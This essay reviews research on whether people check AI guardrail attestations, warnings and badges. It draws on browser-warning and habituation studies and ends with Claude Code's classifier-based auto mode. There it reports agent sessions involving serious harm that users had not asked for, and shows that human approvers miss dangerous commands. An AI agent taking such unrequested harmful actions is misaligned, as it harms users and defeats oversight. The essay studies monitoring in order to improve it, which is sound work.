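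Explanations did affect how people felt about the TEE itself. In the second survey, 80.3 per cent of people who had received information about TEEs said that the use of one made them feel their data was definitely or somewhat safe, compared with 52.3 per cent of those who had received none. Only about 7 per cent of participants had heard of TEEs before the survey, so the name of an unfamiliar technology was apparently enough to reassure about half of those who were told nothing more. Others, including one who summed up the pitch as "trust me, bro there's an acronym", found it suspicious.

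People understood a TEE's features better than its limits. In the first survey, they correctly answered 86.5 per cent of questions about features but only 71.5 per cent of questions about limits. For example, 87.2 per cent knew that the team running the project could access the data, but only 57.2 per cent concluded that the same team could steal it. Some also thought that a TEE guarantees that a program's results are correct.

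McCall and colleagues also gave some participants a list of frequently asked questions whose answers stayed hidden until clicked, and 77 per cent of them opened at least one. This is by far the highest rate of opening technical details in any of these studies, but the participants were paid to take a survey that quizzed them on the subject. The list improved their answers to some questions about features and worsened their answers to some about limits. Reading it could not verify the TEE, because the text would have been the same if no TEE existed.

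When the researchers invited questions in the first survey, 51 people asked how they could be sure the TEE would work. Attestation is meant to answer that question at least partly, but the researchers had none to show them. McCall and colleagues concluded that decisions about TEEs are best left to experts.

### Trust without a check

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how worthless citations affect people's trust in AI answers. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers without citations, while others saw answers with one or five numbered citations that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. For some of those who saw citations, the addresses came from a web search for pages relevant to the answer. For the rest, the system picked addresses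 at random from those found for earlier participants' questions.

Citations raised trust even when they were random. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones did, so some people must have noticed that something was wrong. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants looked at the address behind a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10 per cent, even though doing so only required moving the mouse. Forty-two per cent of participants checked at least once, but hardly anyone did so regularly.

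Those who checked an answer also tended to trust it less. The experiment cannot show whether doubt led them to check or what they found made them doubtful. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. If they are right, a badge that persuades people to trust a bot will also make them less likely to check whether the badge is justified.

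An assurance that raises trust without prompting a check helps honest and dishonest providers alike. Suppose 100 bots advertise a guardrail and ten of them do not run it. If all 100 display a badge and nobody tests the badges, a user who picks one of these bots has a 90 per cent chance of getting one that runs the guardrail, the same as without badges. If testing exposes nine of the ten false badges, 91 bots with badges remain, and the user's chance rises to 90 in 91, or about 99 per cent.

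If nobody tests the badges, users feel safer with every bot, including the ten that skip the guardrail. Dishonest developers may even have an advantage, because they can draw their own badge for free while honest developers pay for the protected hardware. Something similar may explain why some trust seals for websites have attracted worse sellers than average. Users don't have to test a badge themselves, but it is useful only if somebody does and if dishonest providers lose something when they are caught.

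### How often people open the sources

Outside experiments, people seem to check AI answers even less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. Of their Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and most of these summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1 per cent of visits. When there was a summary, they were also less likely to click on an ordinary search result (8 per cent of visits, compared with 15 per cent without one) and more likely to end their browsing session (26 per cent, compared with 16 per cent).

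*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) reports the same figures but cautions that they do not show that the summaries changed people's behaviour. Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, which people may treat differently anyway. The 1 per cent figure is also approximate. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and it collected no more than three sources from each summary, so it will have missed some clicks. But the true rate could be near 10 per cent only if Pew missed most of them.

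A click on a source is an imperfect measure of checking. Some people click because they want to read more, and many searches are too trivial to be worth verifying. An investor deciding what to do with $20,000 has more reason to check than someone looking up an actor's age.

Even people with a reason to check may not do so. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 students a single task, judging the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students got no instructions about the references, and they hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of them in every system. They used ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22 per cent and clicking on about 12 per cent. Most satisfaction scores were above 4 out of 5, and the students often agreed with an answer without looking at any source. Twelve students are too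 few to establish a reliable rate.

People would probably open attestations less often than sources. Most users can read a source and compare it with the answer, and it may be interesting in itself. An attestation, at least in the form the Telegram bot supplies, is a block of data that means nothing to most people. An app could replace it with a button that runs the check and reports the result in words. That would remove most of the effort, but users would still need a reason to press the button.

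One such reason may be a hint that something needs checking. In a laboratory study, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read news articles that an AI tool had helped to write. Some articles had no notice of the AI's involvement, some had a one-line notice, and some had a paragraph describing what the tool had done and how human editors had reviewed the result. After each article, readers could spend a token to see the source. They believed that their tokens were limited, but they could have revealed every source.

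Readers checked sources least with no notice, more with a one-line notice, and most with a detailed one. The detailed notice also reduced their trust in the articles and their willingness to subscribe, while trust stayed about the same with the one-line notice. This suggests that a short, neutral statement can prompt some checking without putting people off, although the sample was small and the researchers had told everyone to read the notice first. Readers' main reason for looking at a source was interest in the topic, followed by trust, and few users are likely to be interested in the hash of a filter program.

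A badge reading "guardrail verified" gives the opposite hint, because it implies that someone has already done the checking.

### Content Credentials on images and video

Signed evidence about individual items is already widely used for photographs and video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Content Credentials, a format published by an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches signed statements about where an image came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. Leica built the format into a consumer camera in 2023, Adobe includes it in its editing software, and some AI image generators add it to their output.

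Like guardrail proofs, Content Credentials can be valid and still accompany something misleading. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA was not designed to determine whether an image is authentic, although some of its promoters have implied that it does so. A genuine photograph of one riot, posted as a picture of another, can keep valid credentials.

Users often can't check an image's credentials, because screenshots and most upload methods remove them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded test material carrying standard signals of AI origin. The platforms labeled only 61 per cent of it and commonly removed the signals. They had also labeled only a third of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit's sample. Users can therefore conclude very little from a missing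 label.

People may also overlook the labels that do appear. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 18 Europeans and Americans about labels for AI-generated images. Many participants had not noticed such labels, even on platforms that used them.

When researchers show people the details, people use them. LeeYouk showed 15 viewers nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, with records of how the creators had used AI. The viewers consulted the records, but approving of a creator's disclosure did not consistently make them trust the picture. That distinction is sensible, because an honest account of how someone made an image does not prove that the event happened. However, the sample was small, and the viewers were taking part in a study about disclosure.

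In an earlier and larger experiment, participants confused the credibility of media with the credibility of the information about its history, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) describes the experiment, which used mock social media posts with a panel showing each item's history. The panel could mark the history as normal, incomplete because someone had used an editing tool that does not support the standard, or invalid because someone had tampered with it. The researchers did not explain these terms beforehand, since users would not get an explanation in real life.

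This is one of the few studies in which people encountered signed evidence that had failed its check, although the researchers simulated the failure and the panel displayed it. The researchers used an "Expand" button to count how many people wanted more details, but clicking it opened nothing.

### What labels do to unlabeled material

Labels can also affect how people judge unlabeled items. In a separate online experiment, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half of the posts had AI-generated images and half had human-made ones, and each half contained equal numbers of true and false claims. One group saw no labels, a second saw every AI-generated image labeled, and another saw one in three posts labeled wrongly.

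The labels helped people reject slightly more of the false claims illustrated by AI-generated images, 84.9 per cent compared with 82.1 per cent without labels. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with ordinary, unlabeled photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

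The label concerned only the origin of the image, but participants seem to have treated it as a judgment on the claim and its absence as a sign that the claim was true. Researchers call the second mistake the implied truth effect. When some items carry a warning, people assume that the others have passed a check. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) notes that, in earlier research on warnings about disputed content, the effect persisted even after researchers explained the labeling policy. However, Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they studied AI labels on news headlines.

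If an AI app flagged only the replies without a valid guardrail proof, users might likewise take every unflagged reply to be true and safe. If the app instead put a badge on replies with a proof, users might distrust good replies from bots that offer no proofs.

Participants were also poor at telling whether the labels were accurate. In the group with wrong labels, 72 per cent said they had noticed AI-generated images without a label, compared with 67 per cent in the group where every label was correct. The question may have suggested this answer, but the two figures should have been much further apart if people could reliably spot faulty labels. A false guardrail badge would be even harder to spot, because an image offers visual clues, whereas a reply looks the same whether or not a filter has screened it.

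### The missing experiment

A brief search in December 2026 found no study in which ordinary users could open a real attestation about an AI system, but researchers have tested similar designs as mock-ups. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a paper on ways to show whether a chatbot's answer is factual, showed interviewees a reply with a bubble underneath reading "Researched". Clicking it would reveal how many sources the chatbot had consulted. The bubble looks much like a guardrail badge, but interviews about mock-ups cannot show how often people would click it in everyday use.

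A better experiment would give people a working assistant for several weeks and let them use it for their own questions, without mentioning security when recruiting them. Jin and colleagues have published the code for guardrail proofs, so the researchers could use real ones. They would assign each participant at random to one of four versions of the assistant:

- replies with no badge;
- replies with a badge and a valid proof behind it;
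- replies with the same badge and a proof that fails when someone checks it;
- replies with the same badge and nothing behind it.

The researchers would record how many people open the proof, how many of those recognise a bad one, and whether they then stop following the assistant's advice. The last measurement matters most. If a badge makes people follow the advice more often, and they follow it just as often when the proof is bad as when it is valid, the badge has raised trust without protecting anyone. Half of each group with a badge could get a button that runs the check for them, and the other half could get the raw data and instructions. Comparing the halves would show how much of the failure to check is due to the effort involved and how much to lack of interest.

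The experiment would have to be large. If people opened proofs as rarely as they open the sources in Google's summaries, 500 participants who each received 20 replies would open only about 100 proofs in total. The experiment would also involve deceiving people, so the researchers would have to make sure the assistant's advice was harmless in every version and explain the deception afterwards.

A fifth group could receive valid proofs for a filter that blocks almost nothing. The button would show a successful check every time, so participants could discover the problem only by asking which filter had run and how well it worked.

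## When warnings that interrupt people work

People can keep reading whether or not they notice a badge. An app could instead respond to a failed guardrail proof with an interrupting warning, as browsers do for a bad certificate. This is a screen that stops users until they turn back or choose to go on. In data from real browsing, people override some of these warnings most of the time and others fairly rarely, although many security researchers used to think that people click past them as readily as they overlook padlocks.

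Even early laboratory studies found that warnings work better when they interrupt people. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an experiment in which Egelman and colleagues sent fake shopping emails to 60 people. The fake site fooled 90 per cent of participants who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 45 per cent of those who saw an interrupting warning in the same browser, and none of those who saw Firefox's interrupting warning. In the bank study, nearly all the customers using their own accounts ignored the missing picture, but only 36 per cent continued past the full-page certificate warning.

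### Certificate warnings in the laboratory and in real use

A browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot confirm that a site's certificate is valid. Somebody may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have forgotten to renew the certificate, and the browser usually cannot tell which.

In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues asked 100 people to look up information on websites and showed them certificate warnings as they did so. On a bank's website, 90 per cent of those using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 overrode the warning, compared with 55 per cent of those using Firefox 3. On a library's website the figures were five to ten points higher. Firefox 2 showed a small dialog box and Internet Explorer 7 a full page that took one click to dismiss, whereas Firefox 3 required several steps. Some participants found those steps so complicated that they asked to switch browsers,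 so the lower figure may partly reflect people who wanted to continue but didn't manage to.

All these rates are probably too high. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment, more than 40 per cent of their participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by recording how Chrome and Firefox users responded to 25.4 million full-page warnings in their own browsers during the spring and early summer of 2013. Nobody had given these users a task or asked them to think about security. The table shows the click-through rate, which is the share of displayed warnings that users overrode.

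| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Firefox's figure for certificate errors comes from only about 11,000 warnings in a test version of the browser, while Chrome's comes from 16.7 million.

In both browsers, people overrode certificate warnings three to five times as often as malware or phishing warnings. The malware and phishing warnings relied on a Google list of dangerous sites that is almost never wrong, whereas many certificate errors are harmless. Users may have learned this from experience, but the warnings also differed in appearance and in the harm they described.

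People also judge a warning by what they already think of the site. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about unfamiliar sites, but on some days ignored more than half of those about sites they had visited before. Someone who has chatted with the same bot for months might dismiss a warning about it too.

Chrome users overrode certificate warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. Overriding took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox, but the extra clicks probably explain little of the difference, because people overrode Chrome's malware warning more often than Firefox's even though Chrome's took more clicks. Chrome also didn't let users override certificate errors on some important sites, such as PayPal, so its override rate left out sites where people might have been more careful. Akhawe and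 Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the two browsers' rates.

Part of the gap came from how overrides were counted, because Firefox by default remembered an override permanently and Chrome did not. Suppose a user turns back from one faulty site and continues to another nine times. The same behaviour counts as one override in two warnings, or 50 per cent, if the browser remembers the first override, and as nine in ten, or 90 per cent, if it warns the user every time.

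Nearly half of those who overrode Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds, and people opened the link to an explanation on only 1.6 per cent of warnings. They responded somewhat to the type of error, overriding 82 per cent of warnings about an untrusted issuer and 57 per cent of those about an expired certificate. Technical knowledge did not reliably make people more cautious. In several comparisons, users of Linux and of test versions of the browsers, who are probably more technical than average, overrode warnings more often than other users.

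### Better behaviour without better understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports on Google's effort to improve Chrome's certificate warning. The old page had the heading "The site's security certificate is not trusted!", a technical explanation and two equally prominent buttons. The new page had the heading "Your connection is not private" and one plain sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords. Its bright blue button took the user away from the site, and the link for continuing appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced".

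In June and July 2014, the team randomly assigned users of Chrome's test releases to different versions of the warning to separate the effect of its wording from the effect of its layout.

| Text | Layout | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.1% |
| New | Old | 67.9% |
| New | New, grey background | 41.7% |
| New | New, yellow background | 46.7% |

The new text made almost no difference on its own. After Chrome adopted the grey version in August 2014, the click-through rate among ordinary users fell from 63 to 38 per cent. It was still 39 per cent several months later, so the page's novelty does not seem to explain the improvement.

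People understood the new page little better than the old one. In short online surveys with 7,537 responses in total, one question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email risked a hacker reading the email, which was the correct answer, or the computer getting malware. Among people who saw the new text, 49 per cent answered correctly, about the same as guessing would produce, compared with 38 per cent for Chrome's old text. Another question asked what a hacker might see if someone ignored the warning on Bank of America's site. Only 18 per cent of those who saw the new text chose bank statements, while 65 per cent chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer.

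Felt and colleagues had considered it more important for people to understand the warning than to obey it, and they describe the surveys as a failure. The result is partly encouraging for attestations, since people may not need to know what a measurement is to heed a warning that a reply has failed its check. But if a layout steers people without informing them, they will follow it just as readily when the warning is wrong. The researchers also could not tell which warnings came from real attacks, so they did not know whether the new page stopped the people who were in danger.

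Firefox's warning page had a picture of a policeman in 2013, but Mozilla later redesigned it. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* shows a replacement headed "Warning: Potential Security Risk Ahead", with a section on what the user can do about the problem.

For *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) collected answers from more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about a real warning they had just seen. Chrome had been using its redesigned page for several years by then. Users gave many different reasons for heeding or overriding the warning, and these varied with the situation. The researchers found no single dominant problem, such as habituation (the decline in attention to a signal as it is repeated), and concluded that further improvement would require clearing up many smaller misunderstandings. The study could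 understate habituation, because people who stop to answer a survey may be more thoughtful than those who click within 1.5 seconds. Habituation is in any case a bigger problem for prompts that people see every day.

### Why most warnings are false alarms

A better layout persuades more people to turn back, but with certificate errors they usually don't need to. Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, analysed 361 million error reports that Chrome users volunteered over a year. Their software attributed just under two thirds of them to mundane causes.

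On Windows, a third of the reports came from computers with the wrong date or time, which can make a valid certificate look expired or not yet valid. On Android, more than a third came from websites that did not send an intermediate certificate linking their own certificate to a certificate authority. Other errors came from Wi-Fi login pages, company firewalls and certificates that had expired, often less than a month earlier. A bug in Avast antivirus caused about 1.5 million warnings a week until the company fixed it. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own mistakes produced the most reports, so people were learning to click through warnings on sites where they might pay taxes. The reports are not a measure of how common real attacks were, because an attacker could have blocked the reports.

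Attestation checks have many of the same weak points, since they also rely on chains of signatures and certificates that expire. They also have some of their own. A developer might update the wrapper program and forget to publish the new hash, or a bot might slightly reword an answer after signing it, as the Telegram bot seems to have done.

Suppose, for illustration, that somebody tampers with one reply in 100,000, and that one untampered reply in 1,000 fails its check because of an expired key or a similar fault. Every 100,000 replies would then produce about 100 false alarms and one real warning, so about 1 per cent of the warnings would be real. Someone who gets 20 replies a day would see a false alarm about every 50 days and a real warning about once in 14 years.

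Let *p* be the share of replies that have been tampered with and *f* the share of honest replies that fail the check. If the check catches all tampering, the share of warnings that are real is *p* / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)). For half of the warnings to be real, *f* has to be about as small as *p*, which here means one failure in 100,000 honest replies, a hundredfold improvement. For nine in ten to be real, *f* has to be about one in 900,000. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the check never misses a tampered reply.

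The true rate of honest failures may be higher than one in 1,000. Acer and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a false-warning rate of 1.54 per cent on the web. At that rate, only about one attestation warning in 1,500 would be real.

Users who override these warnings are therefore nearly always right, and they learn from experience to carry on. They might not notice even when they are wrong, because a tampered reply can read like any other. Weinberger and Felt, in *A Week to Remember*, quote Shlomo Breznitz, who wrote in 1984 that "each false alarm reduces the credibility of a warning system".

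Overriding a warning can be unwise even if the warning is usually false, depending on what people stand to lose and how easily they can get the same thing elsewhere. If acting on a tampered reply would cost the investor the whole $20,000, a 1 per cent chance of tampering means an expected loss of about $200, and asking the question again takes a minute. For a recipe, the same 1 per cent chance would hardly be worth the minute.

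The 1 per cent is also an average over all bots. A bot whose developer had secretly replaced the guardrail would fail the check on every reply, while most honest failures might be occasional. An app could retry a failed check in the background and warn the user only if it kept failing. An expired key would also fail every time, but the app could detect the cause and describe it accurately. Similarly, when a Wi-Fi login page seems to have caused a certificate error, Chrome prompts the user to log in. Acer and colleagues expected four changes to Chrome, including more specific warnings, to replace about a quarter of its certificate warnings.

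### How long to remember an override

Browsers can also avoid false alarms by remembering what a user has decided. Chrome used to forget an override when the user closed the browser, so a person who regularly visited a faulty site might see the same warning every day. Weinberger and Felt tested remembering overrides for longer in an experiment covering 1.6 million warnings. They also measured the "regret rate", which is how often people who had overridden a warning turned back when they next saw it.

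| Chrome remembers an override for | Click-through rate | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 44% | 16% |
| One day | 37% | 16% |
| Three days | 33% | 17% |
| One week | 30% | 21% |
| One month | 26% | 26% |
| Three months | 25% | 26% |

Much of the fall in the click-through rate could come from how overrides are counted, so it does not prove that people became more careful. As in the comparison of Chrome and Firefox, a browser that remembers an override does not repeat the warning, so there are no repeated overrides to count. But those repeated warnings were mostly useless, since the people who saw them had already decided.

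The longer a browser remembers an override, the longer a user who overrides a real warning by mistake stays exposed. Google chose one week as a compromise and introduced it in September 2015. Chrome also tied each override to the particular faulty certificate and dropped it as soon as the site presented a valid one.

An app could use the same rules for attestations. If a user accepted a bot's expired key, the app would not warn them about that key again for a week, but it would show a new warning if the bot's measurement changed in the meantime. Once the bot sent a valid proof, the app would delete the exception.

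### Chrome's prompt for unencrypted sites

Certificate warnings appear for sites whose encryption is set up incorrectly. For sites without any encryption, Chrome for years showed only a passive "Not Secure" label. Since October 2026, Chrome has required users' permission before the first insecure connection to a public site.

DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, give three reasons why the label was not enough. People can overlook it. Chrome cannot show it during the very short unencrypted connections that some sites use to redirect visitors. And it appears only after the insecure connection has put the user's data at risk.

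Google waited until HTTPS was so common that such a prompt would be rare. Even then, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025), a warning on every remaining insecure page would have interrupted roughly one page load in 50, so Chrome warns only about insecure sites the user has never visited or hasn't visited recently. It also skips private addresses, such as a home router's settings page, because their owners can't easily get certificates for them and an attacker would have to be on the same local network to interfere.

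In a trial before the launch, the median user saw fewer than one prompt a week, and the user at the 95th percentile saw fewer than three. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports lower figures from the early rollout, when nearly 95 per cent of desktop users saw no prompt in a given week and fewer than 1 per cent saw three or more. According to Chromium's *Adapting your website for Chrome's "Ask-before-HTTP" warning*, the browser keeps a user's permission for a site for 15 days and renews it at every visit, so a regular visitor may see the prompt only once.

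Google also contacted companies responsible for much of the remaining unencrypted traffic and expected them to switch to encryption before the change took effect. If a company switched, none of its visitors would see a prompt or have to make a decision.

Chrome shows the prompt only after it has tried and failed to make a secure connection, so the prompt is always accurate about that. But an unencrypted connection only gives an attacker an opportunity, and most people who continue will probably come to no harm. Chrome has made the prompt rare enough that people might still read it, but they could learn from experience that continuing is safe.

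### What an attestation warning would need

While guardrail proofs remain rare, an AI app could reasonably start by interrupting users only when a proof is present but fails. If one reply in 1,000 had a proof that failed even though nobody had cheated, a user who gets 20 replies a day would see such a warning about once in seven weeks, well below the frequency Google accepted for Chrome's prompt.

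Yet 99 per cent of those warnings would be false, so people could learn to ignore even rare warnings. To make most warnings true, developers and app makers would have to remove the ordinary causes of failure first. They could renew keys automatically, publish each new measurement before the new program goes into use, and make sure the text on the screen exactly matches the text the hardware signed. Weinberger and Felt's advice for browsers, that warnings should be "meaningful, justified, and rare", covers both frequency and accuracy.

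The safest option should also be the easiest. When Chrome redesigned its warning, the new layout lowered the click-through rate by 26 percentage points, and the new text lowered it by about one. Defaults can also have a strong effect. In Firefox's box for overriding a certificate error, the option to remember the exception permanently was ticked by default, and 79 per cent of users who opened the box left it ticked.

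A safe default for an AI app would be to hold back the reply until the check finishes. Otherwise the user would read the advice before learning that something was wrong with it, much as Chrome's "Not Secure" label appeared after the data had been exposed. Users wouldn't notice the delay with proofs like Jin and colleagues', but they might not tolerate the longer delay with FlashProve's mathematical proofs.

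The warning should also give people another way to get what they came for. A chatbot can do this more easily than a website, because it can often produce an equivalent answer at once. The main button could read "Get a new answer", and if the second reply also failed its check, the app could offer a different bot whose proofs were working. The investor would then lose a few seconds by heeding a false alarm. A message that only told them to be careful would leave them with a finished answer and no obvious reason not to read it.

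The message could be short: "We could not confirm that the safety filter checked this answer." That is true whether the cause is an expired key or a dishonest developer. An accusation of tampering would usually be false.

### Warning or hard block

Browsers sometimes make the decision for the user. A site can use a setting called HSTS to tell browsers in advance to accept only valid encrypted connections, and Chrome then gives users no way past a certificate error. Security engineers call this failing closed, which means refusing to proceed when a check fails or does not finish. In 2013 users could not override 20 per cent of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1 per cent of Firefox's.

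A hard block prevents all mistaken overrides, including those by AI agents acting for a user. It also makes every false alarm worse, because people who know that nothing is wrong still can't continue. In the illustrative case, an app that blocked every reply that failed the check would withhold about 100 honest replies for every tampered one. Frustrated users may go elsewhere, and one of Mozilla's stated goals for its new warning was to keep users from switching browsers.

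The case for letting users decide is strongest when they have information that the software lacks. An employee may know that the certificate on a company's internal site always causes an error, and a traveller may have good reason to distrust the airport's Wi-Fi. A chatbot user facing a failed attestation has hardly any such knowledge, because the reply looks normal and the user cannot tell whether the cause is a forgotten update or a weakened guardrail. Asking that user to choose adds little protection, so blocking the reply is easier to justify than blocking a website, provided that failures with harmless causes are very rare and the user can easily get a new answer.

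A dishonest developer can avoid both blocks and warnings for failed proofs by sending no proof. Web browsers long had a similar imbalance, showing a full-page warning for a site with a faulty certificate but at most a small label for a site with no encryption. Acer and colleagues mention developers who switched to HTTPS and then got customer complaints about errors. If AI apps blocked or warned about failed proofs but ignored missing ones, they would likewise discourage developers from offering proofs.

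A partial remedy, modeled on HSTS, would be for developers to promise in advance that every reply will carry a valid proof. The app would then treat a missing proof as a failure. This would protect users if an intruder later took over the bot, or if the developer quietly removed the guardrail to save money. Developers who never intended to run a guardrail would not make the promise unless the platform that carried their bot required it.

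## What happens when approval is asked again and again

Users have little chance to get used to a warning that appears once in seven weeks. A badge or prompt with every reply would appear about 7,300 times a year for someone who gets 20 replies a day, nearly always with the same good news. Users would habituate to it. In habituation, the brain compares what it sees with its memory of earlier signals and, if the two seem to match, relies on the memory instead of looking closely. A user can therefore miss the one message that differs from the rest without being tired or having decided to ignore it.

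### Attention to repeated warnings

People begin to habituate to security warnings almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, showed people warnings repeatedly while scanning their brains. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that.

People rarely see so many warnings in one sitting, so members of the same group also studied habituation over a working week. *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, by Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, describes a five-day experiment in which 15 people lay in a scanner each day and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times. An eye tracker counted how often their gaze settled on a warning, and the average fell from 9.1 times on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth. Attention recovered only partly overnight. Vance,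 Kirwan and colleagues (2017) found much the same pattern in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*.

Looking less at a familiar warning does no harm if people still respond correctly. To test whether they do, Vance and colleagues set up an Android app store and asked students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Each app first listed the permissions it requested. The students were told to reject any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and they had passed a quiz on these four permissions. They also knew they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many apps they should have rejected.

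The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five permission lists a day on average. At the start, they rejected 87 per cent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected only 55 per cent. They knew the rule, so ignorance can't explain the decline. They may have reasonably learned that nothing bad happened when they broke it, which would not be habituation. But a second group, whose warnings kept changing in appearance, had the same experience and still rejected 76 per cent. The gap suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem.

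Habituation can also spread to a warning the user has never seen. *The Fog of Warnings*, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 600 people recruited online sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture they had to dismiss a notice about their score. At some point a similar-looking simulated Firefox message appeared instead, such as a request to share their location. The reported odds imply that about 25 per cent of people accepted the location request when it was the first message they saw, and about 46 per cent when it followed 14 score notices.

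Two other messages, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros, looked quite different from the score notices. People accepted them no more often after 14 notices than before. The messages also differed in content, so their appearance may not be the whole explanation. To rule out fatigue, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck. Those who had dismissed 14 notices responded to it no faster than those who had dismissed none.

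These results suggest that the obvious way for an AI app to report a failed proof, changing "guardrail verified" to "guardrail not verified" in the same badge, would be close to the worst, because users would already have seen thousands of harmless badges and learned to overlook them.

### Changing the look or forcing people to look

The changing warnings in the app store came in 16 versions, half of them animated, and the researchers rotated them every four days. The changing warnings slowed the decline but didn't stop it. But users who expect a security warning to look different each time may find it harder to recognise a fake.

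Another approach is to make people deal with the important part of a message before they can continue. For one experiment in *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid 872 people to dismiss as many identical pop-ups as they could in five minutes. A line of text in each pop-up counted how many they had dismissed. Partway through, without notice, the line changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The table shows how many people followed the instruction the first time it appeared.

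| Design of the pop-up | Responded at once |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14% |
| Text in high-contrast warning colours | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a delay before "Yes" works | 59% |
| User must swipe the mouse across the text | 58% |
| User must retype the text | 73% |

Bright colours had almost no effect once people had got used to the pop-up. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, compared people who had seen few pop-ups with people who had seen many. More repetition cut the share who responded to an ordinary pop-up to a third, but made no difference with the two designs that forced people to interact with the text.

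The 2013 study also tested these designs in a more realistic setting, where people trying to play an online game had to decide whether to install a plug-in. With an ordinary dialog, 63 per cent installed it when the publisher was "Microsoft" and 61 per cent when it was "Miicr0s0ft", so the misspelling made little difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 60 per cent still installed the genuine plug-in, but only 32 per cent installed the fake.

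Even so, 31 people retyped "Miicr0s0ft" and installed the software. Afterwards, 23 of them could pick out the misspelt name, so they had noticed the problem but carried on. In pilot tests, people who did the same often explained that they had antivirus software and felt safe.

Making people pay attention takes time even when nothing is wrong. Retyping was the slowest design, and swiping still added three or four seconds after people had learned to do it. At that speed, someone who gets 20 replies a day would spend more than six hours a year swiping across messages reporting that a filter had run.

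### One dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it used to ask permission for many of these actions by default. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that new sessions on several of its plans would start in "auto mode", in which a classifier (an AI model trained or instructed to sort cases into categories) decides which actions to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for the change.

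Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for the main experiment. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not depend on session length.

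People were also a poor backup for the classifier, apparently because the commands it missed were hard for them to catch too. The testers blocked only six of those 116 commands, about 5 per cent, so requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the blocking rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

In ordinary use, developers approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users had stopped answering prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any command through.

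Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have done different kinds of work in each.

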